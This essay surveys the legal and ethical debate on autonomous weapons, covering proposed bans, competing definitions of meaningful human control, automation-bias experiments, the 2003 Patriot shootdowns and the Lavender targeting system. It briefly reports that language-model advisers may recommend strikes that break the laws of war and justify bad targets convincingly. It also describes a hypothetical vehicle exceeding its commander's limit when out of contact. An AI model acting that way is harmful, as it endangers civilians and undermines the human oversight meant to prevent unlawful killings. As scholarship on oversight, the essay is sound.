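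They want the United States to develop standards through its own legal reviews of new weapons, explain those standards publicly and discuss them with other governments until shared expectations form. Early weapons could follow simple rules, such as never firing if any human is within a set distance of the target. This approach can start without a treaty and can change as the technology changes. But it gives the states that build the weapons most of the influence over the standards, and a government can abandon an informal norm more easily than a treaty.

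O'Connell's rule partly avoids the problem of small steps, because inspectors could in principle ask how long before the killing a human decided, no matter how many of the weapon's other functions were automatic. The answer would be hard to prove. She says the ban would focus on the type of computer program loaded on a weapon, and an army could replace that program after an inspection.

Anderson and Waxman also reject the claim that a machine lacks something essential when it decides to kill. They think consistently behaving as the law requires is what matters morally, and that whether a human or a machine does so may be incidental. They expect people to agree once they are used to trusting self-driving cars. This would not persuade O'Connell, who thinks a correct decision to kill is still defective if no human conscience was involved. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, Anderson and Waxman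 add that banning research before anyone knows how many lives it might save would be especially wrong. That objection applies better to Human Rights Watch's proposal to ban development than to O'Connell's rule about when a human must decide.

Schmitt and Thurnher thought a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and Anderson (2017) asked why a treaty was urgent for weapons that were still hypothetical. The reports from Ukraine make both objections much harder to defend. Brown (2017), in *Out of the Loop*, argued instead that opposition was not especially useful because the weapons already existed and states would go on using them. O'Connell later answered this kind of argument by saying that states that defied a ban would be breaking the law. That is true, but it does not show that a ban would reduce the number of such weapons.

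### The 2023 article

In 2013 O'Connell admitted that the case against autonomous weapons under existing law rested on "inference and analogy", and she called her central rule new. Ten years later, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she makes the much stronger claim that the weapons are already unlawful, so a treaty would help to spread knowledge of the law but isn't strictly necessary.

O'Connell's argument relies on peremptory norms, which states may not set aside even by agreement. She thinks the prohibition on the use of force and the basic principles of humanitarian law are such norms. She bases them on natural law, the tradition that derives law from lasting moral principles, so in her view neither a new treaty nor a clever reinterpretation can weaken them. She complains that people who praise the accuracy of autonomous weapons skip the question of whether anyone may use force in the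 first place, since an unlawful attack on a country remains unlawful even if it hits only soldiers.

But a country under invasion may lawfully use force, and the prohibition on aggression does not determine which weapons it may use. O'Connell tries to fill this gap by arguing that systems that learn are unpredictable and might even start a war. A weapon sent to attack members of ISIS might "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government also calls them terrorists and treats them as such.

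This is a good reason to forbid weapons that keep learning after launch, but a weaker reason to forbid all autonomous weapons. Engineers can stop the learning before they test a weapon, and they can put fixed geographical limits in a part of the system that does not learn. Such a weapon could not change its own mission, though it could still mistake a protester for a fighter.

O'Connell says that even a fully predictable weapon would be unacceptable without a human conscience. She compares it to the machines that slaughter cattle in the United States, where nobody thinks about the individual animal once people have selected the group. Her step from peremptory norms to this conclusion is the most doubtful part of the article. Many lawyers would agree that states may not contract out of the ban on aggression, but far fewer would give a rule about human conscience the same status.

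In the article, O'Connell endorses conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey rather than setting a time limit. They require, among other things, that someone understands the specific attack, has time to deliberate and can call it off. These conditions are better than a time limit because they would rule out the attack near Bakhmut even if the drones had struck within seconds. O'Connell accepts that they amount to a ban on autonomous systems.

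O'Connell was also a member of a Dutch-sponsored global commission on military AI from 2023 to 2025, according to her CV (Kroc Institute, 2024).

### Where O'Connell and Heyns differ

Heyns bases his objection mainly on the right to life and the victim's dignity. O'Connell mentions dignity in 2023, but she starts from necessity and from the requirement that the person who kills have a conscience and answer for the decision.

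By 2017 Heyns had come to allow for autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, while O'Connell came to believe that the law already forbids the weapons and that states cannot change this.

Heyns and O'Connell would reach different verdicts on a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for enemy radars for six hours. Heyns could probably accept it, because a human chose a place without civilians and a type of target that is easy to recognise. O'Connell's treaty would probably forbid it unless someone could still call it off. This would apply even if the radars were unmanned, because the treaty would cover attacks on property as well as people.

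## What meaningful human control requires

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what it requires, so they may also disagree about whether a drone on a six-hour search for enemy radars is under such control. Some want a person to consider every target. Others would accept a well-informed officer deciding where and when to use the weapon and leaving the rest to the machine.

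### How the phrase caught on

In March 2013 a junior British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But two years earlier his ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 (2013), a British group that works on weapons and the law, pointed out the mismatch in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a government could claim human control over almost any machine. The group therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

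Heyns used similar words on 30 May 2013, when he presented his report to the Human Rights Council. According to NDTV, he said humans should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war". Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) records that this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. A year later the phrase was a major theme of the UN talks.

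People who disagreed about a ban could all support the phrase "meaningful human control" because it committed them to very little. Article 36 (2016) derives it from the premises that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding why, is not really in control. Hardly anyone disputes either premise. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that made dialogue easier and let diplomats avoid arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

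Each side could then define the standard in its own way. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so for its campaigners, requiring such control meant banning the weapons. An army that opposed a ban could say that it already controlled its weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for a Washington think tank, found the same split among writers. Some thought the standard only helped armies obey existing law, a view Arkin could easily accept. Others wanted a new rule that would make an autonomous weapon illegal even if it met all existing rules, which is closer to Heyns's view.

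### What the person in charge has to know

By 2016, Article 36 had divided human control into four elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds as its users expect, fails safely, and works in a way they can understand.
- **Accurate information.** The people who plan the attack know what they want to achieve, what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, what its warhead does, and who and what is in the area.
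- **Timely human judgement and action.** A person decides to activate the weapon while that information is still good, and can intervene later if the weapon operates for a long time.
- **Accountability.** This covers the commander and also the people who build and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and together they determine how much control a person has. An officer who understands a weapon perfectly but knows nothing about the village beneath it has little control over whom it kills.

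Horowitz and Scharre have a shorter list. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the army must have trained the operators, well enough for the operators to control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human is firing it but has no meaningful control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but the pilot judges whether to shoot based on knowledge of what the missile does and what is happening in that airspace.

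In both lists, control depends mainly on what people know rather than on who fires the weapon. However, Article 36 thinks a weapon that operates for a long time after launch may need some way for a human to stop it, while Horowitz and Scharre do not require one.

### How much the human does for each target

Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist whose conditions O'Connell later endorsed, ranks weapons by what the human does about each target. He distinguishes five levels of supervision:

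1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a human has to approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 the ideal and would allow level 2 if the human really deliberates about the targets on the list. He rejects level 3 because people tend to approve whatever a computer suggests. He also rejects levels 4 and 5.

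The levels describe how a weapon is designed to work, but the control an operator has over the same system can vary greatly with the number of targets and the time available. An officer with an hour to review three targets can investigate each one, but may simply accept the software's ranking if there are fifty and the enemy is about to move. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, note that the pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft may have only a split second to decide on a strike.

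In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey helped found, proposed minimum standards about as strict as his level 1. Commanders would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place they are attacking, and would have to be able to respond to any change there. They would also need time to deliberate about the target and a way to call off the attack quickly.

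Horowitz and Scharre object that existing weapons fail this test. Commanders have lacked full awareness of distant target areas since at least the invention of the catapult, whose stones could not be recalled after launch. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems like Phalanx, which can fire without a human approving each shot and have caused little controversy. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that would rule out these weapons, and that such a definition would not identify what is new about autonomy.

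Sharkey's supporters could reply that a stone lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it, so the thrower hardly needs a way to call it back. That need grows the longer a weapon spends searching. This reply supports a flexible rule like Article 36's better than it supports the committee's rule, which would require a way to abort every attack.

The argument from existing weapons shows what states would probably sign, but not how much control is enough. Armies used anti-personnel mines for generations before most states banned them. If we define meaningful human control so that every weapon now in service passes, we cannot use the standard to criticise any of them.

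### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published a more theoretical account in 2018. They say humans have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a rocket launcher because it is firing at a city, but would not attack if a family had taken shelter beside it. A drone tracks these reasons if it attacks the launcher when nobody is nearby and holds its fire when the family is there. It must do this reliably in the situations it may encounter, since a drone that spared the family only because its camera had failed would not be responding to any reason.

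The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone is not responsible for an uncontrollable spasm, because no reason could have stopped it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a person's mind to a system made up of people and machines.

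This explains why the person with the button and the light lacks control. That person never learns of reasons against an attack, such as a family beside the launcher, so those reasons cannot prevent the shot. The same idea implies that control does not always require a human to approve the attack. A drone that broke off its attack whenever a civilian appeared might track its commander's reasons better than one whose tired operator approved every target.

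A drone could satisfy the tracking condition even though no human had thought about the particular person it killed, which should worry anyone who agrees with Heyns. The tracing condition would at least ensure that somebody understood the weapon and answered for it, but that somebody might not have considered the attack.

The word "moral" also causes difficulty. Suppose a commander sends drones to wipe out a village, and they do exactly what he intends. They respond to his reasons, but those are not moral reasons, so the account implies that the drones are not under meaningful human control. Most people would say that he did control them, and it seems clearer to say that he used that control to commit a crime.

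Tracing could be unfair, because an army could appoint someone to take the blame for a weapon they could hardly influence. *Meaningful human control*, an online entry, adds the sensible condition that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack would then bear much less responsibility than the officer who decided that two seconds were enough.

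### Limits that people set before launch

When nobody can supervise a weapon after launch, people can control it only through the limits they set beforehand. There are four main ones:

- **Target type.** A drone that attacks only rocket launchers will threaten fewer civilians than one that attacks any truck, because civilians do not own rocket launchers.
- **Area.** An officer can study a few streets closely, but not a whole province.
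- **Duration.** People come and go, so what the officer knew at launch becomes less reliable. The commander's plans may change too.
- **Number of attacks.** If the software mistakes tractors for launchers, a drone that may attack once will destroy one tractor, while a drone that may attack ten times could destroy ten.

Article 36 insists that such limits alone are not enough. In its 2013 paper, it said that human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. People are legally expected to judge each attack in the circumstances at the time, and Article 36 infers from this that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

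An army could try to get round this by calling everything the weapon does a single attack. Lawyers already accept that one attack can include several strikes, such as those on the vehicles of one column. But the more widely the vehicles are scattered, the less the commander knows about what is near each of them. Article 36 fears that armies will stretch the word "attack" until one decision covers a whole campaign, and it admits that existing law does not specify how far the word can stretch. This seems a real danger, because an officer can estimate the civilian harm from a strike on one column much better than from a day of strikes across a province.

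Heyns gives more weight to limits set before launch. In his 2017 article he asks whether weapons remain "tools in the hands of humans", helping people to decide rather than deciding for them. He thinks closeness in space and time is crucial. But he does not require humans to have full control, or even more control than the machine. He suggests that programming a weapon and being able to override it might be enough, as long as the override is real and events do not move too fast for anyone to use it.

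Heyns also applies the standard to more than single attacks. Humans tend to defer to technology when decisions are complicated, so an army might make a series of individually reasonable choices and end up with algorithms doing most of its targeting. His main worry is that people will lose control over this development as a whole. He thinks only a new legal rule can prevent that, not limits on a single drone's operating area or flying time.

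### The same drone on two missions

A made-up example shows how much limits on area and duration can do. Enemy rocket launchers are hidden somewhere in farmland. An army has an armed drone that looks for launchers and attacks any it finds. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so nobody can contact the drone after launch. The army is considering two missions:

- In the half-hour search, the drone covers 4 square kilometres and may attack once. The officer has just watched live pictures of the area.
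- In the 24-hour search, it covers 100 square kilometres and may attack ten times. The officer has a map and the morning's intelligence report.

Suppose the drone comes across civilians whom the officer did not expect at a rate of 0.01 encounters per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of encounters is the rate multiplied by the area and the time:

Half-hour search: 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02

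24-hour search: 0.01 × 100 × 24 = 24

The 24-hour search covers 25 times the area of the half-hour search and lasts 48 times as long, so it has 1,200 times as many expected encounters with civilians nobody had in mind at launch. The chance of at least one such encounter is about 2% on the half-hour search, while on the 24-hour search the officer can be practically certain that one will occur.

The number of encounters measures how often the weapon will face a situation that the officer did not consider. An encounter need not lead to a death, because the drone may correctly ignore the people it finds. The number depends heavily on the place. If unexpected encounters were a thousand times rarer at sea, the 24-hour search there would have 0.024, about as many as the half-hour search on land. This fits Article 36's remark that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area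 of land.

In this simple model, an army can search a larger area for less time and expect the same number of encounters. It could search 1 square kilometre for two hours, or 100 square kilometres for 72 seconds, and expect 0.02 encounters in either case. But the officer would not have equal control over the two missions. A person can get to know one square kilometre thoroughly, but the battle may change a good deal in two hours.

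A limit on each mission also helps only if someone looks again before the next one. An army that relaunched the drone automatically every half hour would comply with the limit but gain no control. Covering the same ground for the same time would take 1,200 half-hour searches, and the expected encounters would again total 24. Control would improve if an officer checked new pictures before each launch and cancelled some launches. Making 1,200 checks is a lot of work, which is why armies are tempted by the longer mission.

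### Where the accounts disagree

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, offers a test meant for cases like these. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would judge a weapon on three factors:

- Time is the longest period between the moment humans lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon and its last possible attack.
- Geography covers the size of the area and what it is like, so open sea counts as less risky than a few city blocks.
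- Discernment is how well the weapon can judge a target and its surroundings before it attacks.

A weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to do well on the rest. Cook thinks an anti-personnel mine would normally fail, because it can stay active for decades and will blow up a soldier, a child or an animal. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile does well, since it flies for only a few minutes and tracks one chosen aircraft. A planned American vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact falls in between. Cook would improve its result by making it check in regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its list of targets.

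The table applies the accounts to the two missions, assuming that the drone has passed its tests and the officer is well trained.

| Account | Half-hour search | 24-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's levels | Fails, because software selects the target (level 5) | Fails for the same reason |
| Article 36 | Probably passes | Fails, with up to ten attacks on one judgement and no way to intervene |
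| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fails unless the officer has good grounds to expect lawful attacks all day |
| Tracking and tracing | Depends on how well the drone responds to civilians | The same, but much harder to establish |
| Heyns | Probably passes | Probably fails without a working override |
| Cook | Passes with moderate discernment | Passes only with very good discernment, if at all |

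Only Sharkey's levels clearly rule out the half-hour search. His supporters would say that no human chose the launcher as a target or thought about the crew who will die with it. Supporters of the other views can answer that the officer knew the area, the weapon and the kind of target, and that a gun crew shelling the same field would know no more.

Almost everyone has doubts about the 24-hour search, but they would fix it differently. Article 36 would split it into smaller attacks with a human judgement before each. Heyns would want a radio link the enemy could not jam. Horowitz and Scharre would want the officer to know more, and Cook could also accept a better drone.

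Suppose the drone wrongly attacks in one of every hundred unexpected encounters with civilians. The 24-hour search would then lead to 0.24 wrongful attacks on average. If engineers reduced the error rate to one in 10,000, the average would fall to 0.0024. Cook would count this as more human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count it as better tracking. Article 36 might welcome a more reliable drone but would still object, because nobody would have judged the individual attacks. It says its legal argument does not depend on what future machines can do.

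The phrase "meaningful human control" has not settled the dispute between Arkin and Heyns. People who care most about results tend to count a machine's good judgement as human control, while people who think a human must decide do not. It seems misleading to describe a drone's good judgement as human control. A guard dog that never bites the postman is safer than one that does, but its owner has no more control over it if both dogs ignore every command. Accuracy is a good reason to permit a weapon, but treating accuracy and control as separate requirements would be clearer.

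### Too vague to apply?

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition the phrase "risks being only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Cook calls the undefined standard useless and potentially harmful.

Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states say what they require. It prefers "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic, though elsewhere it calls the phrase a "placeholder". This is a fair answer to complaints about the adjective, but it leaves others to define the phrase. Four years after Article 36 listed the elements of meaningful control, SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm research institute working with the Red Cross, was still asking what type and degree of control armies need in practice.

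Accounts of meaningful human control agree on more than their critics suggest. Hepworth, Assaad and their co-authors, drawing on earlier reviews, list four elements that most definitions share: training and clear information for operators, an effective way to intervene, thorough testing, and accountability over the weapon's whole life. But nobody has said how many square kilometres, hours or unexpected encounters are too many for human control to remain meaningful.

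Cook points out that proportionality has no numerical threshold either and that courts often balance several factors. But a commander judges proportionality when most details of the attack are known, whereas engineers and buyers need to know years ahead whether a weapon will be legal. An army could partly solve this by publishing its own limits. For example, it could bar drones without a radio link from missions with more than 0.05 expected encounters. The figure would be arbitrary, like a speed limit, but outsiders could criticise it and inspectors could check whether officers kept to it.

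Many people share control of an attack, so it is hard to say which of them has meaningful control. In a planned air strike, staff officers, lawyers and commanders may choose the target while the pilot only carries out the mission. When troops storm a building, a senior commander sets the rules, a local commander orders the assault, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre argue that nobody needs the complete picture, as long as each person is responsible for their own part.

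That works only if each person's contribution fits with the others. On the 24-hour search, an analyst might supply a map that was accurate last week, an engineer might set the software to ignore small buildings, and an officer might trust both. Even if each did a reasonable job, the drone might fire at a launcher parked beside a new clinic. Article 36 has the better rule here. It accepts that information comes from many people and machines, but wants it brought together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement about the attack.

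### "Meaningful human command"

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. They argue that control in the usual sense amounts to micromanagement. It fails when the enemy jams the communications link, and it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomous machines. Armies already delegate through mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate to machines in roughly the same way.

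They illustrate this with an imagined unarmed vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and asks it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this later and approves.

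In a rescue, that is probably what we would want. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it could not reach its commander, and armed drones will often be unable to reach theirs. Suppose a drone had orders to ask before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house. If it lost its link and attacked because this seemed to serve the commander's purpose, the limit would have failed when the villagers needed it. A safer version would let machines relax limits on route and timing but never on the use of force.

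The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. A lieutenant, unlike a machine, can understand why an order matters, refuse it and stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a main principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, although a commander can have confidence in a well-tested one. They rely instead on the controls and accountability of the whole military unit. Sparrow would ask which member of the unit is responsible for a wrongful death.

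Some of the disagreement is over the definition of meaningful human control. The proposal defines it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is closer to Sharkey's view than to Cook's or Horowitz and Scharre's. An officer who sends the drone on the half-hour search has already stated a purpose, set limits and left the execution to the machine. The proposal goes further on the 24-hour search, which it could allow if the commander had expressed the intent clearly and the drone had been shown to follow it. Hepworth and colleagues aim only to shape such a machine's choices, and do not expect to predict everything it does. That may be acceptable for a vehicle choosing a path through the woods, but it is a weak safeguard for a weapon that will encounter civilians 24 times.

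### Could Arkin's machine pass?

Arkin designed his robot before the phrase "meaningful human control" existed, but several parts of the design fit the idea well. The operator must accept each of the mission's obligations, the weapon works only inside set zones, and its rules are explicit enough for a person to read. One person can stop an attack, although engineers would have to correct the override so that it could never turn a refusal into permission.

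The responsibility advisor comes close to satisfying the tracing condition, because it identifies someone who knows the rules and agrees to answer for the mission. But tracing also requires that person to understand how the robot fails, such as how often it mistakes a shovel for a rifle, and they cannot learn this from the rules of engagement the advisor displays.

Tracking is harder to achieve, because the governor responds only to coded reasons and to facts from the robot's map and sensors. How well the robot tracks human reasons therefore depends mostly on the map and sensors, which Arkin's laboratory took for granted.

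On the half-hour search, a properly tested version of the robot could probably satisfy everyone in the table except Sharkey, largely because the area is small, the time is short and the officer is informed. The governor would help by blocking some mistakes, but on the 24-hour search it could not supply the human judgement about each attack that Article 36 wants.

For now, Arkin proposes using robots beside soldiers in narrow situations, not on missions like the 24-hour search. If a robot can hold its fire in these situations, there is usually time for a human to decide whether it should shoot, provided the communications link works. In those cases, Arkin could accept Sharkey's demand for a human decision and keep most of the benefit to civilians.

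## Whether human supervisors control the weapons they oversee

A person who has time to decide may still leave the decision to the machine. Heyns warned that a person who can override a robot may supervise it in name only, and he counted a weapon supervised this way as fully autonomous. The same worry applies if a weapon needs human approval for every shot but the person approves whatever appears on the screen.

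Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Psychologists also study the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

### Four ways supervision can fail

To stop a wrongful attack, a supervisor has to notice that something needs a decision, understand why the machine chose the target, judge whether the attack is right, and act before the weapon hits. If failures at each step were independent, a supervisor who succeeded at each step 90% of the time would stop only about 66% of wrongful attacks (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

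Noticing a fault is hard because supervisors mostly watch a system that is working properly. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, quotes an American general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert under those conditions.

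Supervisors also can't notice what the software has left out. It may filter out the best option before the commander looks. A list of ways to strike a house, for example, might omit waiting until the family has left. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

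To understand the machine's choice, a supervisor needs information that may come only from the machine. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry comes with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst could check the sources, but the ranking and the estimate would already have influenced how the analyst sees the decision.

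A human supervisor needs time to judge each target. If software proposes 30 targets in ten minutes, one officer has 20 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the officer can check two targets and must reject or approve the other 28 without a proper check. Checking all 30 in the same ten minutes would take 15 officers.

Even a supervisor who judges correctly may act too late. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for people to control each step of the defence. A supervisor may also misunderstand what a command will do, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

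### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify.

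On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they shot the aircraft down. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several failures that compounded one another.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. Radar interference later caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, detected an American F-18 instead.

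Three airmen died in the two incidents. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that phase of the war. Two were friendly aircraft, and the other nine were real ballistic missiles, which the crews engaged successfully. Friendly aircraft therefore made up 18% of the engagements, though 11 is too few to give a reliable error rate.

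A human had to act before the system could fire, but this safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right, an army can hold a supervisor responsible for an attack that the supervisor had little chance of stopping.

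Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews learned from Army culture to trust the system without question, and the Army cut their training after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Heyns wrote something very similar about supervised robots.

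### What experiments show about trust in machine advice

In the largest experiment on this subject, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. Most then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. An estimated 20% of people who knew least about AI switched after AI advice, compared with 25% of those with moderate knowledge and 16% of those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

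But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to listen to someone else.

In a follow-up experiment, future officers behaved roughly as good supervisors should. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets were also almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while it made little difference whether the adviser was human.

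Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the real rate of distrust is unclear. The paper describes counting only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the count appears to include cases in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so the participant had nothing to change. The public group made 7,020 identifications and received AI advice on about 45% of them. Half of those would be in the easier rounds, which gives about 1,580 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 on which the published rates are based.

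Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people trusted a machine far too much in a simulated drone mission. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot that had told them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed with them at random.

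When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those trials, accuracy was 54% in the laboratory, compared with 72% for people's first answers. Online, it was 41%, compared with 65% for first answers, and was therefore below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real military targeting. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as readily to a person. But the task may have been realistic in one way, since participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly, and officers who approve real strikes may not find out either.

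The experiment closest to real targeting found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

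This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a computer, but weaker evidence that they would catch its errors, because an officer who approved too many strikes from both sources would show no bias towards the AI. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, requiring human approval can allow anger to influence strikes, which Arkin wants to prevent.

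The results may differ partly because the cadets, in the easier rounds, could check the wings and tail against a guide for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of an image. An officer who has to judge from a man's phone records whether he is a fighter may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

There is less evidence about advisers built on language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* found that such models risk suggesting strikes that break the laws of war, and that this risk depended more on the model than on the region of the conflict. It tested only the models, so it does not show how often officers would follow their advice. A language model can also write a convincing justification for a bad target, which might make the error harder to spot than a wrong label on an aircraft.

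### Lavender and the targeting of people in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, Israeli software that marks people as suspected militants. Humans approve the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Abraham's anonymous intelligence sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to the text reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians as *Lavender*. An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that in the early weeks of the war one source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". It also reports that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

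If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors if most of them involved men.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Finishing in the same five weeks would take 15 officers at five minutes per name, or about 740 at four hours per name. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". A full investigation of every target may not be feasible, but an army could certainly spend more than 20 seconds on each.

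The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Both describe what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources gave accounts of what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible, since Lavender could be a kind of search engine whose results still need analysis, but the accounts differ on whether anyone did that analysis.

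Later sources disagree too. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes David Kovar, a specialist who has contracts with the US Department of Defense, as saying that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate the targets.

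If commanders told officers to approve targets after a quick look, the officers would have been following orders rather than showing automation bias. The fault would then lie with whoever decided how much checking was needed before a person could be attacked. Such orders could also explain why Israeli personnel were cautious in an experiment but reportedly approved targets quickly in the war.

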